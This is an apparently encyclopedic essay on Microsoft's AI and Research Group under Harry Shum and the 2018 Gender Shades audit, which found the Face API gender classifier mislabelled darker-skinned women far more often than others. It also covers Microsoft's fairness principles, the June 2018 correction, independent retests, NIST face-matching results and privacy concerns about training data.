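# Harry Shum's AI group at Microsoft and the 2018 facial recognition bias controversy

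## Harry Shum's AI group and Microsoft's fairness principle before the audit

In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is male or female. Microsoft's product, the Face API, was wrong for 20.8% of darker-skinned women and 0% of lighter-skinned men, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft ‘Improves’ Racist Facial Recognition Software*. In January 2018, Microsoft had published six principles for AI, with fairness at the top, in a book with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith, and Harry Shum, who led its AI and Research Group. Microsoft announced a correction in June 2018 and later asked governments to pass laws on facial recognition.

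Shum was known for his work in computer vision, the branch of AI that includes face analysis. He earned a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University and joined Microsoft Research in 1996, according to Microsoft's profile page, *Harry Shum*. Two years later he moved to Beijing as a founding member of the laboratory that became Microsoft Research Asia, which he eventually ran. From 2007 to 2013 he oversaw the development of the Bing search engine. He stayed at Microsoft until early 2020.

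Microsoft (2016) announced the AI and Research Group on 29 September 2016 and named Shum the executive vice president in charge. The group combined Microsoft Research with the product teams for Bing, the digital assistant Cortana, the Information Platform Group, ambient computing and robotics. It began with more than 5,000 computer scientists and engineers, and by July 2017 Microsoft (2017) put the number at roughly 7,500. In a post published on the day of the announcement, Shum argued that isolated laboratories would not produce complete AI products and that researchers needed to work alongside services that already had very many users (Microsoft, 2016).

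### What the Face API did

The Face API was an application programming interface, a way for one piece of software to call on another. A developer's program sent a photograph to Microsoft's servers and got back data about the faces in it. Microsoft sold it as one of its Cognitive Services, a set of ready-made AI functions for vision, speech, language and search that ran in Azure, the company's cloud. According to Microsoft's description on 1 March 2018, a few weeks after the audit, the service located faces, estimated their attributes and emotions, judged whether two faces belonged to one person, and picked out people whom the developer had labelled beforehand. An update released that day raised the number of people it could learn to recognise to a million.

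The controversy is hard to follow without distinguishing between these functions. Face detection finds where the faces are in a picture, as a phone camera does when it draws a box around each person before the shot. Gender classification labels a detected face "male" or "female". An advertising screen in a shopping centre might use it to choose between two advertisements without identifying the passer-by. Face verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification searches among many known people, as when a photo album gathers every picture of the same grandmother.

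Gender Shades tested gender classification, and error rates on one task cannot be assumed to apply to another. For example, a phone may unlock without error for a woman whom a gender classifier labels as a man. A shortage of darker-skinned faces in the training data could still plausibly harm performance on all such tasks. Press reports often blurred the distinction between tasks. Corbett and Vanian (2018), in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology*, gave 20.8% as the error rate "when identifying women with darker skin tones", which readers could easily take to mean that the software mistook one woman for another.

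### What Microsoft had promised about fairness

Shum spoke publicly about bias before anyone outside Microsoft had published a figure for the Face API. In December 2017, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, he told a television interviewer that an image search for "CEO" would turn up attractive photographs but would leave out women and Asians. CGTN's *The bias of Artificial Intelligence* reported the remark as a comment on English-language search engines in general. Bing, which Shum had once run, was part of his group at the time. Ranking pictures in a search is a different problem from labelling faces correctly, so the remark is not evidence that he knew of the Face API's problem. It does show that he regarded results skewed by sex and ethnicity as a defect in working products, including those of his own industry.

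Microsoft published its AI principles on 17 January 2018 in *The Future Computed*. In the book's release note, Smith and Shum said they had written the foreword and credited their teams with the contents. But later that year, Microsoft's *Technology, ethics and the law*, an account of a visit by Smith to Singapore, described the two men as the book's co-authors. The difference matters because the foreword only lists the principles. Besides fairness, they cover accountability, transparency, inclusiveness, privacy and security, and reliability and safety. The detailed text on fairness is in the second chapter and sets out the company's position.

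That text opens with the sentence "AI systems should treat all people fairly" and then explains that a system should not affect "similarly situated groups of people in different ways". For example, patients with similar symptoms should receive the same recommendation, and so should loan applicants in similar financial circumstances. These examples fit the Face API only loosely, because a gender classifier doesn't recommend anything. Still, two groups of people who each supply a clear photograph are similarly situated in every respect that ought to matter, and a product that mislabels a fifth of one group and nobody in the other affects them differently. On any ordinary reading, the Face API already breached the principle when Microsoft published it.

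The first source of unfairness Microsoft identified was the choice of training data, the examples from which a system learns. In the book, Microsoft argued that this data must represent the real world well enough, or at least the part of it where the system will be used. Its example was a facial recognition system trained only on adult faces, which may do badly on children because their facial structure differs. The example does not mention skin colour, but the same reasoning gives a likely cause of the poor performance on darker-skinned women that Buolamwini and Gebru were about to report.

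They did not suppose that representative data would be enough. A hiring system might learn from accurate employment records that most software developers are men and then favour men, because the records reflect an unequal world. People can also turn a sound prediction into an unfair decision. The book's example is a loan officer who sees "70 percent risk of default" and refuses everyone with that score, though nearly a third of those applicants would repay. The remedies match these diagnoses:

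- design teams that reflect the diversity of the world and include experts in the subject at hand;
- human responsibility for consequential decisions about people;
- further research on techniques for detecting unfairness, such as methods that check whether training data is representative and record where it came from.

The fairness text sets no measurable test. It does not list groups to compare, specify a quantity to compare them on (such as the error rate), or set a limit beyond which a product fails. Microsoft also did not commit to publishing its products' accuracy for each group. Under the next principle, reliability, it recommended systematically evaluating data and models and sharing information about possible inadequacies in training data, but it gave no figure or deadline. The omission can be defended on the grounds that a book of principles is not an engineering manual and that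 a single threshold could hardly suit both a loan model and a face classifier, though this defence would be stronger if the thresholds had existed elsewhere in the company.

Before the audit, in an interview for Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI* (2018), published the day Microsoft's book on AI came out, Shum said that existing algorithms contained "a lot of bias", in the data, the models and the training, and that nobody yet had the solution. He said Microsoft would ideally have "shipping criteria", tests that every AI system had to pass before release, like those it already applied for accessibility to disabled users. "But we're not there yet," he said. Such tests would have caught an error gap of twenty percentage points, provided that they compared the right groups. More than a year later, Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019) still described the move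 of ethical checks into product release cycles as recent.

### The Aether Committee

Microsoft had an advisory body for such questions, the Aether Committee, whose name abbreviates "AI and ethics in engineering and research". It brought together senior people from engineering, research, consulting and law. In *The Future Computed*, Microsoft gave it the job of defining best practices, formulating internal policy and helping to resolve ethical questions about products, research and customer projects. According to the page *Aether Committee* on Eric Horvitz's website, one of its working groups proposed criteria in 2017 for identifying "sensitive" uses of AI that should go through a special review before deployment. The criteria covered risks of serious injury, harm to a person's legal position or life opportunities, and restrictions on human rights, including freedom from discrimination. They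 were meant for choosing which projects to review, and did not set an acceptable difference in accuracy between two groups.

The committee already existed by 29 March 2018, the date that has been mistaken for its founding. In July 2017, Horvitz (2017) wrote in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences* that Microsoft had "recently announced" an Aether panel, with members from every division, to advise chief executive Satya Nadella and the senior leadership. *The Future Computed* also described the committee ten weeks before the March date. On 29 March, Nadella (2018) told the whole company in *Satya Nadella email to employees* that Shum and Smith "have established" the committee, and Redmond Channel Partner (2018) reported this as the announcement of a new one. This misreading probably explains the mistaken date.

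Sources differ on the year the committee was established. Horvitz's website and Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, a 2020 company document, give 2016, while MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* gives 2017. Since Horvitz's site also calls 2017 the committee's first year, Microsoft most likely decided to create it in 2016 and started it in 2017. Either way, the committee was in place before the audit appeared.

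Accounts of who founded and led the committee also differ. Nadella credited Shum and Smith with founding it, and GeekWire (2018) named the same pair as its leaders that June. Horvitz's website lists Smith and Horvitz, a director at Microsoft Research, as co-founders, but not Shum, and lists Horvitz as chair from the start. Axios wrote that Smith and Shum led the committee "at the executive level", which may mean that they were its sponsors in top management while Horvitz ran its work. Shum did have responsibility for the committee, but the only evidence that he founded it is one sentence from Nadella.

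### Who ran the Face API

The evidence on whether Shum was responsible for the Face API before the audit is mixed, although his title suggests that he was. An undated Microsoft Research profile of the executive Lili Cheng places her in the AI and Research division and lists Cognitive Services, including vision, among her responsibilities, so the unit that sold the Face API was in Shum's group at some point. But Microsoft was also building up AI products in its cloud division under another executive vice president, Scott Guthrie. In 2017 it created a Cloud AI Platform organisation there under Joseph Sirosh. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft reorganize Cloud, AI and Data platform business units* lists Azure Machine Learning and the Bot Framework among that organisation's products, but not Cognitive Services.

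Even the formal boundaries between groups were unclear. Cheng's profile lists the Bot Framework among her responsibilities as well, and in July 2017 Microsoft counted Azure Machine Learning among the product groups in Shum's organisation. Sirosh, whom eWeek identified as head of the Cloud AI Platform group, announced the Face API update of 1 March 2018, but this is weak evidence that his group was responsible for the product, since an executive may announce a colleague's work.

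In an email of 29 March 2018, Nadella announced two new AI product teams, both under Guthrie. Eric Boyd's team covered Cognitive Services, Azure Machine Learning and the AI platform. Alex Kipman's covered the company's speech and vision teams, which were to continue building "core building block cloud services" for outside customers. Shum kept AI and Research as a separate engineering organisation, and GeekWire also reported that he would keep AI research while the two product teams went to Guthrie. Nadella wrote that Boyd and Kipman would "take guidance on all AI-related areas" from Shum and work closely with his group.

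The email does not name the Face API. Going by the email's wording, the service might have gone to Boyd as part of Cognitive Services, or the engineers who built its models might have gone to Kipman with the rest of vision. Both men now worked for Guthrie, so the product was in his division from the end of March either way. When Microsoft announced the correction in June, it credited the team that developed its facial recognition technology, which was sold through Azure Cognitive Services, and the bias and fairness experts who had worked with that team.

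Shum was therefore formally an adviser on the correction, and the superior of any Microsoft Research scientists among those experts. It is unclear which executive oversaw the Face API team between the audit's publication and 29 March, because no document places the team under a particular executive in February 2018. If the arrangement in Cheng's profile was already in place while Microsoft was building the version that Buolamwini and Gebru tested, Shum's organisation produced the faulty version and Guthrie's produced the repaired one.

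## What the Gender Shades audit tested and found in Microsoft's product

The Face API that performed so badly in Gender Shades was the version on sale in April and May 2017, about nine months before the results appeared. Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had already run her profile picture from a TED talk through several companies' online demonstrations. According to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, the project's web page, two of them found no face in it and two others got her gender wrong. To find out whether this was just bad luck with one photograph, she needed many faces sorted by skin tone and gender, but the existing collections had too few darker-skinned women.

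### Building the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

Researchers score face software on shared sets of labelled photographs called benchmarks. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) assigned skin types to the people in two of them. IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, contained 500 public figures, of whom 79.6% were lighter-skinned. Adience, a 2014 benchmark for gender classification with about 2,200 usable subjects, was 86.2% lighter-skinned. Only 22 people in IJB-A, or 4.4%, were darker-skinned women, so a gender classifier could mislabel all of them and still score 95.6% on the whole set.

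Gender Shades introduced the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a set of 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Legislators are public figures whose photographs governments post online, and these six countries ranked high in the world for women's share of seats. In her book *Unmasking AI* (2023), Buolamwini writes that she also considered Olympic teams, but athletes are not typical in age and build. She passed over some Central American parliaments with many women because their members' skin tones seemed to fall in the middle of the range. The PPB therefore compares people from the two ends of the skin-tone range and is not a sample of the world's population.

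The authors classified skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. They preferred it to race because racial categories vary between countries and each covers many skin shades. Three people, including both authors, labelled every portrait for skin type and gender, and a dermatologist gave the definitive skin type. The authors then merged types I to III into a lighter-skinned group and types IV to VI into a darker-skinned group, so that an error of one step would usually not change a portrait's group.

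The labellers' judgement could still make a difference at the border between skin types III and IV. Buolamwini recalls that with such faces, facial features, national origin and perceived ethnicity influenced the labellers as well as skin. Choosing countries from opposite ends of the scale separated the groups more clearly, but another team might still have labelled some faces differently.

### Microsoft's error rates

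Buolamwini wrote a program that sent each portrait to the commercial gender classification services that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii then offered to the public. Megvii's product is called Face++. Microsoft's service returned "male" or "female" without a confidence score. Its documentation included a warning that the algorithms "may not always be 100% precise" but no accuracy figures for any gender benchmark.

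Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3% (93.7% accuracy), the lowest of the three. The rate was 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, and 12.9% for darker-skinned people and 0.7% for lighter-skinned people. Neither comparison gave the error rate for darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru also reported results for four groups defined by both gender and skin tone. The numbers of faces in the last column below are calculated from the percentages in their paper.

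| Group | Faces in the PPB | Microsoft's error rate | Faces mislabelled (approximate) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 56 |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 19 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 5 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0 |
| All | 1,270 | 6.3% | 80 |

The 10.7% error rate for women averages very different rates for darker- and lighter-skinned women. Darker-skinned people made up 46% of the PPB but accounted for about 94% of Microsoft's errors (75 of 80). Darker-skinned women alone accounted for about 70%. IBM's error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men, and Face++'s rates were 34.5% and 0.8%.

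The main table in "Gender Shades" probably has the names of two rows swapped, "positive predictive value" and "true positive rate". Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate there as 1 minus the positive predictive value, which for women would mean the share of "female" labels that the software gave to men. If the Face API labelled 61 women "male" and 19 men "female", then 506 of its 525 "female" labels were correct, a positive predictive value of 96.4%. The table lists almost the same number, 96.5%, as the true positive rate. The published error rates are the share of each group that the software mislabelled, as most people assumed.

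The error rates are also estimates from groups of a few hundred. If the 271 darker-skinned women were a random sample, their true error rate could lie between about 16% and 26%, and even the low end is far above the rates for the other groups. Finding no errors among 385 lighter-skinned men is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. In *Gender Shades*, the master's thesis that contained the first version of the audit, Buolamwini (2017) attributed between 0.4% and 3% of the classifiers' errors to lighter-skinned men. The perfect score in the later paper may therefore depend on the treatment of one or two photographs, but the error gap hardly depends on them.

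Outsiders can no longer repeat the test on the same pictures. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has stopped providing them because European privacy law now protects many of the faces. The League promised in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* to release the companies' original responses instead.

### Whether poorer photographs explain the gap

One objection to the audit is that it measured differences in the quality of the parliamentarians' photos. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Lighting varied most in the pictures from Rwanda and Senegal, and cameras' default settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. A classifier that could otherwise classify darker-skinned women accurately might still fail on dim or badly framed pictures of them.

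To check whether image quality explained the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African portraits separately. These had resolution comparable to the European ones and the most consistent pose and lighting in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), and they showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's Face API misclassified the gender of 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, or about 37 of 154, and made no errors on lighter-skinned women or on men of either skin group.

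That rate is higher than the rate for darker-skinned women in the PPB as a whole, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. The comparison with lighter-skinned women is less certain because South Africa supplied only about 27 of them, and finding no errors on 27 faces is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. But if the true error rate had been the same for them as for darker-skinned women, the chance of finding no errors would have been less than one in a thousand.

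The objection has some merit for the men. Since the Face API was right about all the darker-skinned men from South Africa, its 19 or so errors on darker-skinned men must have come from the other five countries, mainly Senegal and Rwanda. Subtracting the South African figures from the totals gives similar error rates for those five countries, roughly 15% for darker-skinned men and 17% for darker-skinned women. Poorer pictures may well have caused many of those errors. Buolamwini and Gebru claimed only that image characteristics did "not fully account for" the disparities, and their numbers support that claim.

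Gender Shades also did not attribute the errors to skin tone alone. It suggested that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the training data. The researchers could not check this because none of the companies disclosed the data they had used.

Ten months later, IBM researchers tried to separate these causes in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018). They collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and digitally changed only the skin tone. When they lightened the skin of 212 darker-skinned women, IBM's classifier corrected its answer for only five of them with one method and nine with another. The classifier was right about 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. Hair could not fully explain the errors, however,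 because other classifiers that were given only the face, with the hair cropped away, still did worse on darker-skinned women. The researchers suggested that the lips, eyes and cheeks played a part, as did makeup, which their own test model treated as a strong sign of a woman.

This evidence concerns IBM's software, not Microsoft's, and it comes from a company that the audit had embarrassed. Brightening a finished picture also cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. Still, the result agrees with Buolamwini and Gebru's caution, and it affects the choice of remedy. Adjusting the brightness of pictures might be enough if skin tone alone caused the errors, but if the classifier recognizes too narrow a range of faces as female, the company needs to train it on a wider range of women.

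### The limits of "male" and "female"

An error in this audit means that the software's classification differed from the label people had given the portrait. The labellers relied on names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance. Buolamwini writes that when some portraits did not match her expectations of how men and women look, she searched the parliaments' websites for titles or pronouns. She came to call what she was recording "perceived gender".

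"Gender Shades" used two gender labels because the products did, and called this view of gender "reductionist". The companies did not say whether their software was meant to detect biological sex or gender identity. The audit therefore has no results on how the Face API treated transgender people as a group, and both labels were wrong for anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

Hal Abelson, a computer scientist on Buolamwini's thesis committee, questioned what harm it did if a program got a member of parliament's gender wrong. Buolamwini thought the mislabelling was itself an injury to dignity. She also argued that companies used the same machine learning techniques to identify people, including criminal suspects, and that a mistake there could lead to a wrongful arrest. She and Gebru listed identification and verification among the tasks that future audits should examine.

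### A co-author inside Shum's group

Gebru, one of the paper's two authors, worked for Microsoft by the time it appeared. She was a graduate student at Stanford during the research and then became a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. The paper lists her Microsoft email address. She belonged to a New York group that studied fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI, and like everyone at Microsoft Research, she worked in Shum's organisation.

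Shum's group did not conduct the audit. The tests took place before Gebru joined, and the paper grew out of Buolamwini's thesis. In Bend Bulletin's *Facial recognition technology is accurate — if you’re a white man* (2018), a reprint of a New York Times article, Gebru described her role as advisory. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that the New York laboratory had many outspoken women, including the researchers Hannah Wallach and Kate Crawford, and that "even the men were very supportive". She was speaking of the laboratory in general and did not mention Shum or any reaction from the Face API team.

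### Disclosure and Microsoft's first statement

Buolamwini sent the findings to all three companies in December 2017. She labelled the companies A, B and C so that none would learn who the others were before publication. The MIT Media Lab's page gives the date as 22 December, while a later account gives the 19th. On either date, Microsoft had the results about four weeks before it published its fairness principle in January. Buolamwini writes only that she contacted Microsoft "representatives", so it is unclear whether the findings had reached Shum or Smith by then.

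The New York Times brought the story to the general public on 9 February with *Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy* (Lohr, 2018), which the Bend Bulletin reprinted. Buolamwini presented the paper on 24 February at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency at New York University, this time naming the companies.

Microsoft first responded with a short statement to Buolamwini, which the MIT Media Lab posted on the project's page and the New York Times quoted in part. The company called the fairness of AI "a critical issue for the industry" and said it had "already taken steps to improve the accuracy of" its facial recognition technology. It promised to invest further in accuracy and in research to "recognize, understand and remove bias".

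Microsoft neither disputed nor expressly accepted the findings, and it did not mention women or skin colour. It may have taken the steps it described as "already taken", since the tested version was by then most of a year old, but it gave no details, so nobody outside the company could tell.

IBM was more forthcoming than Microsoft. It reproduced the findings on its own test set, invited Buolamwini to its New York offices on 26 January and gave her accuracy figures for a new model, which she showed at the conference. Microsoft's statement contained no error rates, old or new, and no date for a better version. It named no executive, so there is no basis for attributing it to Shum or Smith.

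## The June 2018 correction and the independent retest

On 8 June 2018, Harry Shum gave the commencement address to computer science graduates at the University of Washington. He said many people feared lost jobs or robots taking over, but "My concern is AI bias." According to GeekWire's transcript, he called for systems that "recognize all faces, equally well across our diverse world". Anyone with a set of labelled photographs can check whether a product does this, which makes it easier to test than anything in the January text on fairness. The Face API that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested would have failed that check. Shum mentioned neither the product nor the audit, although Microsoft announced its correction 18 days later.

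Shum told the graduates that data sets and models had "mirrored back to us" the biases of society, a problem that "technology alone can't solve". He advised them to travel, learn from other cultures and work in diverse teams, citing Microsoft Research, with laboratories in the United States, Britain, China and India, as an example. The speech is good evidence of what he thought about bias but doesn't show what he did about the Face API, which had been in Scott Guthrie's division since the end of March.

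### What Microsoft changed

On 26 June, Microsoft announced that it had cut the gender classifier's error rates by "up to 20 times" for darker-skinned men and women and by nine times for all women. The Face API team had expanded and revised its training and test data, begun collecting more data with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier to give more precise results. Microsoft gave no further details about the changes to the classifier.

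Revising the test data was probably as important as adding training data, since even a total failure on darker-skinned women can go unnoticed in a benchmark with as few of them as IJB-A. Microsoft also wrote that training data had to cover hairstyles, jewellery and eyewear as well as skin tones, which fits what IBM's researchers found later that year about women with short hair.

Two scientists from Shum's organisation appear in the announcement: Hanna Wallach of the New York laboratory and Ece Kamar of the Redmond laboratory. Wallach said that she and her colleagues had discussed with the product team how to detect bias, diversify the training data and test systems before release. Cornelia Carapcea, a program manager for Cognitive Services, credited Wallach's group with helping to build a dataset "that held us accountable across skin tones". Kamar researched tools that help engineers find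 blind spots in training data, such as a shortage of darker-skinned women, and she described the correction as mainly a technical challenge. The announcement does not credit her with any particular part of it.

Microsoft did not name Shum, Buolamwini or Gebru in the announcement. It referred to "recent concerns" about commercial products and linked to the Gender Shades project in a list of further reading. It did not describe its test set or publish error rates from before or after the change. Without those rates, readers could not tell how good the new classifier was, since a twentyfold reduction would lower a 20% error rate to 1% but a 40% rate only to 2%. Microsoft also qualified the improvement with "up to", so the full reduction may have applied to only one group.

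### The August 2018 retest

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) provided evidence from outside Microsoft. Deborah Raji, a student at the University of Toronto, and Buolamwini ran the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) through the Face API again on 21 August 2018. They had not given the benchmark to any company in the meantime. The last two columns below compare the improvement they measured with the one Microsoft had announced.

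| Group | Error rate, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 | Measured reduction | Microsoft's claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 1.52% | about 14-fold | up to 20-fold |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.33% | about 18-fold | up to 20-fold |
| All women | 10.7% | 0.90% | about 12-fold | 9-fold |
| All faces | 6.3% | 0.48% | about 13-fold | none |

The error gap fell from 20.8 percentage points to 1.52. Microsoft's claims hold up well. The result for all women was better than announced, and the 18-fold improvement is close enough to the claimed 20-fold, since Microsoft must have used different photographs.

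The ratios are imprecise because so few errors remained. An overall rate of 0.48% means about six mistakes in the whole benchmark, four of them on darker-skinned women and one on a darker-skinned man. One more mistake on a darker-skinned man would have cut the 18-fold reduction to nine-fold. For darker-skinned women, four errors are consistent with a true rate between about 0.4% and 4%. Even the top of that range is about a fifth of the 2017 figure, so the product had clearly improved a great deal.

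In calculating error rates, Raji and Buolamwini left out any portrait in which the software found no face. The 1.52% error rate for darker-skinned women corresponds to four mistakes among 263 or 264 portraits, but the PPB contains 271 darker-skinned women, so the Face API apparently missed seven or eight of them. The same arithmetic suggests that it missed between 11 and 19 of the 318 darker-skinned men. A developer whose product gets no answer might well count that as a failure, which would put the error rate for darker-skinned women at a little over 4%.

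IBM's results show why a company's own figures need checking. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the benchmark, but the retest found 16.97%. The rates differed largely because IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors counted every answer. Megvii's error rate for the same group fell from 34.5% to about 4%.

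Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that Gender Shades had not covered. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a small face recognition company, misclassified 22.50%. Neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

### Whether the audit caused the correction

*Actionable Auditing* attributes the improvement to the public naming of the companies, and Gender Shades is still credited with it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes it as an external audit that "led to fairer AI systems". The timing supports this. All three companies released new versions within about 190 days of receiving the results in December 2017, and the largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had focused on. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, performed about as badly in August 2018 as the named companies had a year earlier.

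But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start, and two companies make a very small comparison group. Microsoft had also said in February that it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy. If that was true, some of the work began before the press coverage, though not necessarily before Buolamwini's private message in December. The study cannot separate the effects of the message and the publicity, since all three companies received both. IBM fits the publicity theory less well, because it had new results ready for Buolamwini to show on the day she first named the companies at the conference.

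Amazon's later record strengthens the case for audits. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports an October 2019 test of software from Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai on a new set of photographs. Raji and Buolamwini had already named Amazon, but no earlier audit had covered Clarifai. Amazon's error gap in gender classification was now 0.50 points, and Clarifai's was 19.10. It is hard to believe that both rounds of improvement were coincidence. The first audit very probably sped up Microsoft's correction and determined which group it helped most, but how much the newspapers added is unknown.

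### The risk of fixing only what the audit tested

Microsoft did not have the PPB, but it could have prepared for the test by assembling a close copy, as IBM's researchers did. A classifier tuned to official portraits of African and Nordic politicians might have done badly on everyone else.

The new test in *Saving Face* largely resolves this worry. It used 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups by skin and gender. Microsoft's software classified 99.94% of the photographs correctly. Its single mistake, on a darker-skinned woman, accounts for the whole error gap of 0.25 points. However, these pictures were easier than those most customers would send. The celebrities were among the most photographed in their groups, and the source collection was public, so any of the companies might have trained on it.

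Raji and colleagues also tested tasks that earlier audits had not covered, and Microsoft did much worse on them. Its software's age estimates, counted as correct if they were within eight years, were 29.47 percentage points more accurate for lighter-skinned women than for darker-skinned women. The researchers suggested that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have tested. Sixteen months before this test, Microsoft had said that its new data collection would focus on three things, including age. Part of the gap may come from the photographs, because the darker-skinned women in them were 37 years old on average, the lighter-skinned women were 32, and software may find some ages harder to estimate than others.

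Microsoft also lagged in face detection, scoring 93.56% while Amazon and Clarifai both scored above 99%. It scored 4.25 points lower on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. This is consistent with the August 2018 retest, from which some portraits seem to have dropped out. The gender classifier had become very accurate on the faces it received, but face detection, an earlier step in the same service, still failed more often for some darker-skinned people.

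Raji and colleagues concluded that passing an audit should not be taken as proof that a system is safe. They called their own benchmark "a very low bar" that could catch a bad product but was not enough to justify selling a good one. They also argued that gender classification could harm people even when it was accurate, by reinforcing stereotypes and excluding those who are neither men nor women. Microsoft eventually withdrew its gender classifier.

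### Matching faces is a different problem

Gender Shades and the retest examined gender classification, not whether the Face API could tell one person from another. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) pointed out that people had widely cited gender classification results against face recognition, which works differently. Face recognition software turns each of two photographs into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. If the similarity reaches a threshold the operator has set, the software treats the two faces as the same person.

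This kind of software can fail in two ways. In a false negative, it fails to match two pictures of the same person, as when a phone does not unlock for its owner. In a false positive, it matches pictures of two different people. The phone's owner can usually try again, but a false positive in a police or immigration search can lead to an accusation or an arrest.

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and in the mugshots Black people had the lowest rates. False positive rates varied far more, often by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the good-quality application photographs, they were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people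 and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters here too.

So the people who cited Gender Shades against face recognition were relying on the wrong test, but they were right that many of these products were less accurate for some groups than for others. Making a product more equal need not reduce its accuracy. NIST (2019) found that in searches of large databases, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. Microsoft's gender classifier also became more accurate overall as its error gap narrowed.

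False positive rates are often only one in many thousands, but they add up in a search because the software compares each face with everyone in the database. The chance of a false alarm is roughly the error rate for one comparison multiplied by the number of people in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (last updated 22 December 2025) gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats. If the software wrongly matches one pair in a million, each innocent visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of triggering an alarm, and with 10,000 visitors a day the staff will stop about five of them. If the error rate is a hundred times higher, as it can be for some groups, one innocent visitor in 20 will trigger an alarm.

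According to more recent results in that document, some developers have reduced the differences since 2019, but the leading algorithms still generally make more errors on some groups than on others. With one algorithm, about one in 16 searches for an East Asian woman who was not in the database produced a false match, compared with one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. The database held more than five times as many East Asian women, which created more chances for a false match. After adjusting for that, the rate for East Asian women was still about 15 times as high.

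None of this establishes how well Microsoft's matching software performs. NIST's chart comparing false matches across groups includes an algorithm from Megvii but none from Microsoft. The June 2018 correction doesn't establish it either, because Microsoft claimed only to have improved the gender classifier.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken facial recognition matches. Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

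### The privacy cost of more faces

If under-representation causes errors, the obvious remedy is to collect more pictures of the people who are missing. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* supports this for face matching as well, reporting that false positives occur even in excellent photographs and that having too few faces from a group in the training data can cause them. However, Microsoft did not say in June 2018 where its new pictures came from or whether the people in them had agreed.

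Microsoft Research, in Shum's organisation, had already run into this problem. In 2016 it released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of the faces of about 100,000 celebrities, for training and testing recognition software. The dataset was ethnically diverse by one measure. Raji and colleagues found ethnicity labels for some 42,000 of the names, of whom 37% were white, 21% Black and 19% Asian. By comparison, 75% of the people on Clarifai's list of celebrities were white. Microsoft nevertheless withdrew the dataset in 2019, but it could not recall the copies that other people had already downloaded.

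Raji and colleagues argued that fame is a weak excuse for using people's pictures without consent, and they applied this criticism to their own celebrity benchmark. Public figures may have accepted that others will use their pictures, they wrote, but never agreed to their use in testing face recognition, and people cannot opt out of a dataset they do not know exists. They added that the burden falls unevenly. Their source had far fewer pictures of Black people, so selecting a balanced set made each of those pictures twice as likely to be included as a picture of a white person. The people whom the software served worst therefore give up the most privacy to improve it, and may then face more accurate surveillance.

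This is a strong objection to taking pictures without asking, but a weaker one to using diverse data. A company can pay volunteers who know what they are agreeing to, though this is slower and more expensive, and it doesn't settle how customers will use the improved product.

### Shum and Wallach on the source of bias

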